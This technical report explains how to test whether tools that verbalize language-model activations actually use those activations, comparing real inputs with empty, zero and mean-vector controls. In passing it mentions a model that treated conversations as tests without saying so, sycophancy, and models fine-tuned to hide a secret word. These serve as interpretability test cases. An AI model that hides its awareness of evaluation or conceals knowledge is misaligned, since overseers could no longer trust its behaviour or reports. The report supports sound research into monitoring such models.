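# Input-Ablation Controls for Tools That Read Activations into Language

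## How activations are turned into text

An input-ablation control tests tools that describe a language model's internal state in words. Such a tool copies some of the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing a text, and passes them to a second language model, which writes a description of them. The control removes or replaces those activations and leaves everything else unchanged. If the descriptions are just as good afterwards, there is no evidence that the second model was using the activations.

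Most of these tools date from 2024 or later, and developers already use them in safety work. Anthropic used one to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the tool revealed signs that the model was treating some conversations as tests without mentioning it in its output. Such a finding is weak evidence if the describing model would have written the same thing about any input.

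### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. This first vector is the token's embedding. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen of them. Every layer has two parts. An attention module moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, each part computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Leaving out a normalization step, at every position:

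vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention update + MLP update

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation, which the tools in this report take as input.

Attention carries information forward through the text, so the activation at the last token of a paragraph can hold information about the whole paragraph. This is why many tools copy only one or a few vectors. Because all layers add to the same sum, an activation from layer 18 has as many entries as one from layer 2, and a researcher can copy one into the other's place. However, the later layers may not be able to use a vector from a different layer. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) conjectures that the shared sum gives all layers a roughly common format, and offers its results as support.

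Older methods extract less information from an activation. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, tests for one property the researcher chose in advance. The logit lens applies the model's output step to a middle layer and lists the tokens the model would give the highest probability if it stopped there. A tool that writes sentences could in principle report anything, including properties nobody thought to test for.

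### One readout from start to finish

Turning an activation into text involves a target model, which is the model under study, and a reader, which receives the activation and writes about it. The reader is often a copy of the target model. In an example from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the target model processes a movie review, and the researcher wants to find out whether the model's activations carry the review's sentiment.

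1. The researcher runs the target model on the review.
2. At layer 18, the researcher copies the activations at three token positions. This gives three vectors.
3. The researcher writes a separate prompt for the reader. It consists of the words "Layer 18:", three placeholder tokens, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" In practice the placeholder is an ordinary question mark.
4. The reader starts processing this prompt. After its second layer, the software changes the activations at the three placeholders, using one copied vector for each. This step is the injection.
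5. The reader completes its remaining layers and generates an answer, one token at a time, in the way any language model does.

The reader receives three vectors, at three positions, and a question in plain English. It does not receive the review's text, so the vectors are its only source of information about this particular review. It can also draw on what it learned in training about reviews and the questions people ask about them.

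### Readers that nobody trained for the job

The first readers were off-the-shelf models given a suitable prompt. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced the *Patchscopes* framework, in which the prompt can set up a pattern for the model to continue. One of their prompts has the form "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The activation at the final question mark is replaced with the one copied from the target model. If the reader continues the pattern, it outputs the word that the injected vector stands for. Other prompts, such as "Tell me facts about X" with the vector in place of X, are meant to draw out more information. The framework also allows a mapping function to transform the vector before it is injected, which helps when the reader and the target are different models.

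Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt of this kind to follow how a target model worked out a name. They copied the activation at the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers. The earliest readings were about Great Britain, later ones were about the Great Depression, and the ones after that described Alexander. They also cautioned that, although moving the vector to a new prompt guarantees that nothing else from the original text gets in, the reader's later layers can add information of their own to the output.

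SelfIE appeared at about the same time and works on the same principle. Its prompt asks the model to repeat or summarize a message, which is a row of five placeholders, each replaced with the same activation. Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on text-adventure worlds, where it had to choose between two possible states of an object. It chose correctly in roughly 60 to 80 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent for guessing, and did about as well as a probe trained on 100 examples.

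Chen and colleagues also ran into the problem that input-ablation controls address. Given an activation for Mount Everest, the reader might write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction. The name may come from the vector, while the rest is what a language model tends to write after the name. To separate the two, they scored every word of the output:

relevancy = probability of the word with the injection − probability of the word without it

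Both terms are conditioned on the earlier words of the output. A word that is as likely without the vector as with it scores near zero. One of the earliest activation readers therefore already included an ablation, applied word by word.

Untrained readers are at a disadvantage because ordinary text training does not prepare a model to process a middle-layer activation inserted at a placeholder. Barez and colleagues point out that the inserted vector can push the reader's computation into a state unlike any that occurred in training. Later work has mostly addressed this by adding a training step.

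### Training an adapter, or the reader itself

The lighter option is to freeze the reader's weights, at least at first, and train a small network, called an adapter, that converts activations into a form the reader can use. The adapter plays the same role as the mapping function in Patchscopes. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a design from an earlier tool called UAV, whose training starts with the adapter alone. In this version, the adapter turns one activation into 64 artificial token embeddings, which are placed before the reader's instructions. Since the adapter also handles differences in vector size, the reader can be a smaller model from another family. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a single shared reader with one adapter for each target model.

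The heavier option is to fine-tune the reader, which means training it further on examples of the task. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) named the task of answering open-ended questions about activations *LatentQA*. Each of their training examples combines an activation, a question and the right answer. To create examples with known answers, they gave the target model an instruction, such as to reply with a touch of "triumphant hubris", and had another language model write questions and answers about the behavior the instruction calls for. They collected 16,732 such examples and trained a copy of the target model on them. They also recognized that a reader given the activations from the instruction itself could recover the instruction's words and answer from those, so for part of the training they supplied only the activations from the conversation that followed.

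Activation Oracles are LatentQA readers trained on more data and more kinds of it. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples:

- 64,000 came from the LatentQA data.
- 336,000 were yes/no questions built from seven existing classification datasets, on matters such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true.
- 600,000 asked the reader to produce the words just before or just after the spot where the activation came from. Any text will serve for this, and no one has to label it.

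Karvonen and colleagues trained a small set of weights added to the reader (a technique called LoRA) rather than updating its full weights. Training took about 10 hours on a single H100 chip for a model with 8 billion parameters. They drew activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model, and only from the original model, not from fine-tuned versions. The resulting readers still work to some degree on fine-tuned versions, which is the source of most of the interest in them.

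### Natural language autoencoders

All of these fine-tuned readers need examples with known answers, and a researcher can only write those for things that are already known about the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed that requirement. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, is a reader in the usual sense: it receives an activation and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that description and has to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match. The measure is the fraction of variance explained:

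FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from the mean vector)

The mean vector is the average activation over many texts. A reconstructor that produced this vector for every description would score 0, and a perfect reconstructor would score 1.

Training directly from copies of the target model failed because the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries. They cut texts off at random points, copied the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a model would need to keep track of at that point. This warm start brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. In reinforcement learning, the verbalizer produces several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely.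 A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep the text readable.

A natural language autoencoder always gets the same prompt, which requests four or five short snippets about the vector, so users don't ask it questions of their own. According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), Oracle Lens, another 2026 tool, also pairs a reader with a way to turn text back into activations.

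The reconstruction score measures how well the reconstructor can rebuild the vector from a description, so a description can score well while getting details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this often happens. They use the term "confabulation" for a specific claim that nothing in the source supports. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The theme was usually right, and the rate of claims they could show to be false stayed roughly flat during training.

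### Two injection rules

Tools insert the copied activation, v, into the reader in different ways, and the method affects what it means to remove v. The older method replaces h, the reader's own vector at the placeholder, with v, sometimes after rescaling v. A natural language autoencoder rescales v to a fixed length, then substitutes it for the placeholder's embedding before the first layer.

Karvonen and colleagues began with replacement and ran into trouble. During training, the activations at the placeholder positions grew to 20 times their normal length when the injection came after the first layer, and to 100,000 times when it came after the second. They switched to addition:

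h' = h + |h| · v/|v|

Here |h| is the length of h, the placeholder's vector. Dividing v by its own length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by |h| makes it as long as h. The sum therefore combines the placeholder's vector with an injected vector of equal length. Its length is |h| · √(2 + 2cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two vectors, which is about 1.4 times |h| when they are at right angles and never more than twice |h|. The original length of v is lost, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) accordingly describes the target model as supplying only a direction.

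Both rules are cases of the formula h' = a·h + b·v, where a and b are adjustable numbers. Replacement sets a to 0, and the Activation Oracle rule sets a to 1 and b to |h|/|v|. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) uses the general formula to apply Activation Oracles to image-generating diffusion models.

| Reader | Rule | Where the vector enters |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | Replace | Any layer the researcher chooses |
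| SelfIE | Replace, at five placeholders | Layer 3 |
| LatentQA | Replace | Layer 0, the first |
| Activation Oracles, open models | Add, at the placeholder's own length | After the second layer |
| Activation Oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 | Replace, at a constant length | Layer 0 |
| Natural language autoencoders | Replace, at a constant length | The placeholder's embedding |

The name "Activation Oracle" covers readers with different injection rules, so a control designed for one may need changes for another. The length of the injected vector, called the injection scale, can determine whether a reader works.

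### The secret-word task

To test a reader, a researcher needs to know a fact that is in the activations but not in the target model's input text. Otherwise the reader can succeed by text inversion, which means recovering the input text and answering from it. One widely used test is based on the party game Taboo. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built it for *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, each to give hints about one secret word without ever saying it. The words came from a list of common English nouns.

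The secret word appears nowhere in the training data. Another language model wrote the conversations, in which the assistant gives hints and the user guesses wrong or asks for another hint. A model trained on them has to infer the word from the hints. A follow-up by the same group, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), used 300 such conversations for each word. It mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, because training on hints alone might have left an unnaturally strong trace in the activations and made the task too easy.

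The hints are a weakness of this test because good hints reveal the secret word. When Cywiński and colleagues gave the hints to a separate model with no access to activations, it named the right word 54.5 percent of the time, and for 95 percent of the secret words it succeeded at least once in ten tries. A reader that receives activations from the hints could also be inferring the word from what the hints say.

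Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by taking activations from a prompt that contains no hints. They told the target model "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", copied activations from that prompt, and asked the Activation Oracle for the secret word. The oracle was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. Always guessing the same noun would be right for at most one of the 20 models, or 5 percent, so it cannot explain this result. Still, about four in five answers were wrong words, given in the same form as the right ones.

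### An answer either way

Readers almost never decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues tested five of them on texts of up to 64 tokens, giving each reader one activation from the last token and asking about the text's gist and details. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes answered 98.9 percent of the time and scored 0.027 out of 1, while SelfIE answered 97.9 percent of the time and scored 0.120. The trained readers answered practically every question and scored far higher, at 0.423 for the Activation Oracle, 0.475 for LatentQA and 0.492 for UAV. But even UAV missed about half the credit, and the answer rate doesn't show which answers lost it.

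Training does not remove the reader's habit of answering and may strengthen it, because every example in a question-answering dataset ends with an answer. The reader gets no practice in reporting that a vector is empty or unreadable. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer even when confidence is low, and Anthropic's summary of the same work warns that they might "confabulate plausible guesses". The question also makes guessing easier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles of their own and asked one to explain a model's answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks. It confidently gave an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Simple rewordings of a question changed their evaluation scores by up to 10 percent in either direction, even though the activations were the same.

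A natural language autoencoder is given no question that could hint at an answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to what it mentions unprompted. But it does have a fixed prompt that specifies four or five snippets, and it writes in short, headed paragraphs, a style it learned from Claude's summaries and kept throughout training. There is no reason to expect it to write less, or less confidently, when the vector contains nothing useful.

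In the movie-review example, the output is just "yes" or "no". Because Karvonen and colleagues built their classification questions to have about as many "yes" answers as "no" answers, a reader that ignored the three vectors would still be right about half the time. On any one review, its answer would look the same as that of a reader that had used them.

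## What it means for a reader to use its input

To test whether a reader uses its vectors, a researcher has to keep the question fixed, change the vector and check whether the output changes. Use therefore describes how a reader behaves over many activations. There are also several levels of use, and evidence for a weaker level is easily mistaken for evidence of a stronger one.

### A definition

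Let q be the question, h the injected activation or activations, and y the text the reader writes. The reader is a language model, so it assigns a probability to every possible text, and p(y | q, h) is this distribution. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) describes an Activation Oracle in the same terms. For a fixed question q, a reader uses its input if p(y | q, h) changes with h across the activations in the test set.

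Whether a reader uses its input depends on the question and on the test set. A reader may use an activation when the question is about sentiment and ignore the same activation when the question is about verb tense. It may also distinguish texts about cooking from texts about football, and so use its input on a test set that contains both, yet write the same thing about every football match.

The definition also covers changes in probability that may not show in the text. If "no" has a probability of 0.9 for one activation and 0.6 for another, the reader uses its input, even though its most likely answer is "no" both times. For this reason, Bersia and Gaintseva record the probability and rank of the right word as well as the word the oracle writes.

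The conditional mutual information between text and activation measures how strong the dependence is:

I(Y; H | q) = average over h of Σ_y p(y | q, h) · log₂ [ p(y | q, h) / p(y | q) ]

Here p(y | q) is the reader's distribution averaged over all the test activations. The formula compares the reader's distribution for each activation with this average. The result is zero if the distribution is the same for every test activation and positive otherwise, so a reader uses its input exactly when the result is positive.

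Suppose half of a set of movie reviews are positive and half are negative. If a reader answers "yes" to every positive review and "no" to every negative one, its answers have 1 bit of mutual information with the reviews' sentiment. If it says "yes" to 60 percent of the positive reviews and 40 percent of the negative ones, they have about 0.03 bits. A reader that gets every review backwards also scores 1 bit, because mutual information doesn't depend on which answers are right.

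This number measures only what reaches the text, and the activation may hold much more. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes a related distinction between Shannon's mutual information and the part that a given family of models can use for prediction. Another reader or a probe may be able to extract a fact that one reader misses.

### Four grades of use

Requiring only that the text depend on the activation in some way is a weak standard. Researchers usually want to know whether the activation makes the text more accurate, whether it provides information about the specific example and not only its topic, or whether it reveals something about the target model. A reader can meet each of these stronger standards without meeting the next.

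*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives two sentences that share a topic but describe different events: "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". In a hypothetical test, a target model has read one of them and is about to say who has the book now. The researcher asks the reader which name the target model will give. The table shows invented answers from five readers. In the third column, the target model is about to name the wrong person.

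| | "Alice lent Bob a book" | "Bob lent Alice a book" | "Alice lent Bob a book", target model errs | Mean vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the target model will give | Bob | Alice | Alice | – |
| Reader ignores the vector | Carol | Carol | Carol | Carol |
| Output varies, no more accurate | Dan | Emma | Frank | Carol |
| Reader picks up the topic | Bob | Bob | Bob | Carol |
| Reader picks up the example | Bob | Alice | Bob | Carol |
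| Reader picks up the target model's state | Bob | Alice | Alice | Carol |

A reader that turns different vectors into different irrelevant names depends on its input but gets no useful information from it. A reader that writes "Bob" for every story about lending, and other names for other topics, does better with the real vector than with the mean vector, but it cannot tell the two sentences apart. A reader that does tell them apart may be relying on text inversion, and the target model's mistake shows whether it is.

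Real readers have fallen short at each of these points. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, asked an Activation Oracle which number a model was about to produce. It answered "the number 10" for four arithmetic problems whose answers ranged from −8,369 to 2,408. They caution that the right number might still have had a high probability, which they did not check. In another experiment, on politically censored topics, the oracle's answers were as good or better with no activation injected, so any dependence on the activation did not help.

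To test for more than the topic, Lek and colleagues have a separate language model answer a question from the reader's explanation. They then repeat this with the explanation of a closely related text that has a different answer. The score is

log [ probability of the right answer given the matching explanation ÷ probability given the other one ]

An explanation that mentions only a loan of a book scores zero. When Lek and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders for three open models, the average score rose from 0.6–1.1 at the start of reinforcement learning to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred updates. With natural logarithms, a score of 1.2–2.4 means the matching explanation makes the right answer roughly 3 to 11 times as probable, so these explanations carry information about the particular text.

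The last grade concerns privileged information, which Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, define as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. To test for it, researchers hold the text constant while the model's state varies. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model either a complete puzzle or one with a key fact missing, then forced it to write the same words in both cases and took activations from those words. In 53 of 54 pairs, the oracle gave both versions the same verdict on whether information was missing. In a related test, they edited the reasoning before the point where they read the activations. The oracle updated correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time by repeating a keyword from just before that point. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues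 (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, include a similar task in their benchmark, with identical tokens taken from different contexts.

There is also evidence that readers do use their input. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizers had been trained only on the original models, yet their explanations named the concealed word at 14 to 27 percent of token positions. The user's message was the same for all three words, so the verbalizers could not have determined which word to name by recovering that message.

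### From a gap to a conclusion

Mutual information is hard to estimate for free text, because a reader rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Researchers score the texts instead and compare averages:

control gap = average score with the real activation − average score with the ablated activation

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (*Conditional probing*, 2021) used a similar subtraction for probes. They trained one probe on a baseline together with the representation, and another on the same baseline together with a vector of zeros. The difference in performance estimates what the representation adds. Because the second probe was trained with the zeros, it could learn the best guess available without the representation. A reader usually gets no such training, so it may do worse than a sensible guess when given a zero vector, and the gap then overstates what the real vector contributed. Also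 comparing the real score with that of the best constant answer, such as the most common label, helps to catch this.

The argument from a control to a conclusion has three premises:

1. Both runs use the same prompt.
2. The same rule scores both sets of outputs.
3. Nothing except the vector differs between the runs.

If all three hold, and the gap is too large to be chance, the gap is due to the vector.

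If the researcher injects one activation for every token of the source text, a reader can infer the text's length from the number of placeholders in the prompt, whatever the vectors contain. If complaints tend to be longer than praise, the reader could then classify sentiment above chance even with every vector blanked out. A control that deletes the placeholders along with the vectors also changes the prompt by removing this length cue.

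As is usual for Patchscopes, Li and colleagues injected the activation at each of the reader's layers in turn and counted a question as answered if any of the resulting texts contained the answer. Their LatentQA reader got one try. On a dataset of fictional people with shuffled attributes, Patchscopes named the right favorite board game 27 percent of the time and the LatentQA reader 1 percent. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to Patchscopes' many tries and the small number of likely games. An ablated run therefore needs as many tries as the real one. Even then, applying the same scoring rule to both runs can favor one of them. Li and colleagues looked for the answer in the first 20 tokens, which penalizes long-winded text, so a vector that merely made the reader more concise would raise its score.

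The test should change nothing but the vector. Injecting the vector that was already there is one way to check whether the injection software itself disturbs the reader. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) describes this check in an experiment that passed activations from one model to another. Sending the receiving model's own activations through the injection code gave exactly the same score as no injection, 8.84 percent. The software that collects the activations must also stay the same. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, switching to a different attention implementation changed one model's activations, with a cosine similarity to the originals as low as 0.87.

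Even when the premises hold, a gap caused by the vector may not come from information in the vector, because the replacement may itself lower the score. In the Pythia experiment, random vectors of normal length brought the score from 8.84 percent down to zero. A real activation that contributed nothing would still have shown a gap of almost 9 points against them. Lek and colleagues add a condition with no explanation to their comparison, which lets them report the gain from the matching explanation separately from the loss from the mismatched one.

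A reader may also respond to the mere presence of a real activation. Suppose that 70 percent of the reviews are positive and that, when asked whether a review is positive, a reader answers "yes" to any real activation and "no" to a zero vector. It scores 70 percent with real activations and 30 percent without them. Despite this 40-point gap, the reader gives every review the same answer, so the mutual information between its answers and the reviews is zero. Comparing it with the best constant answer, which also scores 70 percent, reveals the problem. Injecting activations from other reviews does too, and it lets the researcher score each answer against the label of the review that supplied the vector.

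A gap of zero is also ambiguous. The reader may ignore the vector, it may produce text that varies with the vector in ways that do not affect the score, or the activation may lack the information. A probe can help to check the last possibility.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher runs the secret-word task on 20 target models, each with a different word, and gives them all the same ten prompts, which contain no hints. This produces 200 activations. The reader gets the same question each time and always writes its most likely answer. In the control, the researcher injects the mean vector in place of each activation, so the reader's input is identical in all 200 runs. It answers "moon" every time and is right only in the ten runs from the "moon" model.

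| | Mean vector right | Mean vector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation right | 8 | 56 |
| Real activation wrong | 2 | 134 |

The reader is right 64 times with the real activations (32 percent) and 10 times with the mean vector (5 percent). The control gap is 27 percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the uncertainty from the paired differences. Each run counts as +1 if only the real activation gave the right answer, −1 if only the mean vector did, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.27, or 27 percentage points. If the 200 runs were independent, the standard error would be 0.033 and the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 20 to 34 points.

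The runs are not independent, because ten of them come from each target model. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, accuracy varied by an order of magnitude from one secret word to another. Suppose that here the real activations add 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 right answers for eleven of the words, lose 2 for "moon" and change nothing for the other eight. Miller's clustered formula adds up the differences within each word before squaring them:

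standard error = √[ Σ_w (D_w − 2.7)² ] ÷ 200 = √244.2 ÷ 200 ≈ 0.078

D_w is the net number of right answers gained for word w, and its average is 2.7. The interval now runs from about 12 to 42 points, more than twice as wide as before. Miller found a larger correction, a factor of three, on a real reading-comprehension test. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, most published evaluations give no error bar.

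A permutation test measures how often a gap this large would appear if the labels "real" and "mean vector" were interchangeable. The researcher swaps the two labels for some words and not others, keeping each word's ten runs together, and recomputes the gap. With 20 words there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to do this. In 1,536 of them, including the actual labeling, the gap is at least 27 points, so the p-value is 1,536 ÷ 1,048,576, or about 0.0015.

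With more words, a researcher would try only a random sample of the relabelings. If b out of w sampled relabelings produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1) ÷ (w + 1), a formula that *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) justifies under stated conditions. Zero matches in 9,999 relabelings therefore give a p-value of 0.0001. Some software reports zero instead, and *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains that this is wrong because the actual labeling always counts as one match.

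None of these statistics is needed to show the weakest kind of dependence. This reader always writes its most likely answer, so one changed answer is enough if the software gives repeatable results. The interval and the p-value help in judging whether the improvement would hold for other secret words.

The example also reaches the strongest grade because all 20 target models receive the same prompts. Recovering the prompt perfectly would not let a reader tell the models apart or exceed 5 percent.

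### When accuracy misleads

Accuracy can miss a reader's dependence on its input if the reader has a default answer. Bauer and colleagues found that Activation Oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" regardless of the question. They tested the original oracle on detecting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from activations in a model's chain of thought. Its accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but ranking the examples by the margin between its scores for "Yes" and "No" just before it answered gave a ROC AUC of 0.83.

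AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The curve plots the share of positives correctly flagged against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold for flagging an example changes.

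In an invented set of eight examples, the "Yes" minus "No" margins are −0.4, −0.9, −1.8 and −2.4 for the four sycophantic examples, and −1.5, −2.2, −2.6 and −3.1 for the other four. Every margin is negative, so the reader always answers "No" and its accuracy is 50 percent. But in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic example, the sycophantic one has the higher margin, so the AUC is 0.81. If the reader answered "Yes" whenever the margin was above −2.0, it would get six of the eight right.

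AUC also suits input ablation because, with an empty input and an identical prompt, every example gets the same margin, so all pairs are ties and the AUC is exactly 0.5. It is less sensitive to wording than accuracy is. A forum post about the same work, *building better activation oracles*, reports that changing "sycophantic" to "somewhat sycophantic" in the question can easily move accuracy by 20 percentage points, while the AUC stays fairly stable.

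Bauer and colleagues attribute the near-chance sycophancy results of Jakkli and colleagues largely to this default. That is doubtful as a full explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues already reported AUCs, of about 0.55 to 0.60. Differences between the two groups' test setups may account for some of the gap. What the AUC ranks also matters, because an AUC computed from plain yes/no answers is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, so a reader that always answers "No" again scores 0.5.

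A high AUC shows that the vector affects the reader's probabilities, an effect that accuracy can miss. It does not show that the reader picked up anything beyond the text of the chain of thought. It is also little help to a user who sees "No" every time, and accuracy better measures what that user gets. For tasks with more than two answers, researchers can compare the probabilities of all the candidates. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* did this for the 20 secret words, and accuracy on Qwen3-8B rose from 41 to 65 percent. When the reader answered in free text, nearly all of its wrong answers had been words outside the list, such as "secret" and "password".

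## Giving the reader nothing, a zero vector or the average activation

The simplest ablation gives the reader an empty input, which is the same for every example and so carries no information about any particular one. A researcher can leave the placeholder as it is (no injection), inject a vector of zeros, or inject the mean vector. These are different tests, and a reader can show a large control gap on one and none on another.

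| Empty input | Under replacement | Under the Activation Oracle rule | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | The placeholder's own vector stays | The placeholder's own vector stays | Everything the activation adds, shared or specific |
| Zero vector | The position holds only zeros | Undefined (0/0) | The same, plus any harm done by an unfamiliar input |
| Mean vector | The mean takes the placeholder's place | The mean's direction joins the placeholder's vector | What sets this activation apart from the average |

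### Leaving the placeholder alone

Without an injection, the reader processes its prompt as ordinary text. In the movie-review example, the prompt is "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", so the question is about three question marks. A trained reader was trained only on prompts with injections. Without one, it may still guess an answer, or it may respond like an ordinary chat model and say there is no text to judge. On a yes/no task, that reply scores zero, well below guessing, which inflates the control gap.

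The control changes different things under different injection rules. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) used a reserved token with no ordinary meaning as the placeholder, to keep the placeholder's own meaning out of the reader's text. The paper notes that this precaution is unnecessary when the injected vector replaces the token's embedding, since no layer then processes the original token. Turning the injection off in that design removes the activation and also brings back the placeholder token, which was absent from the real run. Under the additive rule, the placeholder's vector is present in both runs, so only the activation is removed.

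The additive rule is undefined for a zero vector because it divides the injected vector by its length, which gives 0/0. Some software returns an error value. PyTorch's standard normalization function divides by the length or by 10⁻¹², whichever is larger, so it returns zeros, and adding them leaves the placeholder unchanged. A researcher should define the control as an unchanged placeholder from the start. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* puts a coefficient s, normally 1, in front of the added term, and setting s to 0 gives this control.

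Vectors that are almost zero cause a problem because the rule enlarges them to the full length of the placeholder's vector. Karvonen and colleagues also injected differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original model, to find out what the fine-tuning had changed. Where it changed almost nothing, the difference is mostly rounding error, so the reader receives noise at normal strength when it should receive nothing.

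The same problem affects comparisons between tools. In the side-by-side test of readers in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, the Activation Oracle added its vector to the placeholder's activation, while LatentQA, SelfIE and Patchscopes replaced that activation. A zero-vector control would have left the placeholder's activation unchanged for the oracle but erased it for the other three.

### What a model does with a vector of zeros

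When the supplied vector replaces the existing one, a zero vector is a valid input, but it resembles neither token embeddings nor real activations. We can trace its path through a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose attention and MLP modules have no bias terms (constants added to their outputs).

1. Before each module, the model normalizes the vector. It divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries and multiplies the result by a learned factor. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, so zeros stay zeros.
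2. The attention module multiplies the normalized vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. All three are zero.
3. The module scores each earlier position by multiplying the query with that position's key. With a zero query every score is 0, and equal scores give equal weights. The placeholder therefore takes a plain average of the values at all positions up to and including its own.
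4. The model multiplies this average by another matrix and adds the result to the zeros. The next normalization brings the new vector up to roughly the usual size, even if it is short.

After half a layer the position is no longer empty. It holds an indiscriminate blend of the reader's own prompt.

The zero key also affects later tokens in that first attention module. They give the zeroed position a score of 0, but it still gets some weight, because the module converts each score s into a weight proportional to eˢ. The zeroed position gets 0.7 percent of the weight if a later token gives 19 other positions a score of 2, and 28 percent if it gives them a score of −2. Since the zeroed position's value is zero, the token takes in that much less from the other positions. In GPT-2, by contrast, normalization adds a learned vector, so a vector of zeros comes out as that fixed vector.

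A poor answer after a zero vector may therefore come from this odd computation, and would then be weak evidence of what the real activation contributed. Researchers also can't assume that zeros are equivalent to the average. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two in ordinary language models. It disabled the 1 percent of units most involved in a grammatical task, by setting them either to zero or to a single mean value, and correlated the resulting losses of accuracy. The correlation was 0.988 to 0.999 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations were close to zero. It was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose means often differ clearly from zero. The experiment concerned single units and involved no reader, but the same reasoning applies to an injected vector, because zero and the mean are interchangeable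 only if the mean is near zero.

### The average activation

Any activation h is the sum of two parts:

h = m + d

Here m is the mean activation vector and d is this activation's deviation from it. Injecting m keeps what activations have in common and removes d.

Suppose that m has length 9, and that every deviation has length 3 and is at right angles to m and to the other deviations. (Such deviations cannot average to exactly zero, but over thousands of texts the discrepancy is negligible.) Each activation then has length √(81 + 9) = √90, or about 9.5. The cosine similarity of two activations, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for right angles, is

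cos(h₁, h₂) = (m + d₁)·(m + d₂) ÷ (|h₁| |h₂|) = 81 ÷ 90 = 0.9

Even unrelated texts produce activations that point in nearly the same direction. An activation's deviation from the mean makes up only a tenth of its squared length but contains everything that distinguishes one text from another. The mean vector has a cosine of 0.95 with each activation, so it is a far less unusual input than a zero vector. This holds only when the mean is large relative to the deviations. If the mean had length 3 and the deviations had length 9, the cosine would be 0.32, and the mean vector would not resemble any real activation.

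A reader might respond only to the part of its input that lies along m. In the first example this part has length 9 for every text, so the reader gives the same answer for every text and for the mean vector. (Random sampling may change the wording, but the changes don't depend on the text.) Its description would fit whatever the averaged texts share. For a set of movie reviews, it might write that a critic is assessing a film in an informal style, which is true of every review and so doesn't distinguish them. The control gap against the mean vector is zero. The gap against no injection could still be large, because the reader writes about films only when its input contains something typical of a film review.

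Running both controls separates the two contributions:

score(real) − score(none) = [score(real) − score(mean)] + [score(mean) − score(none)]

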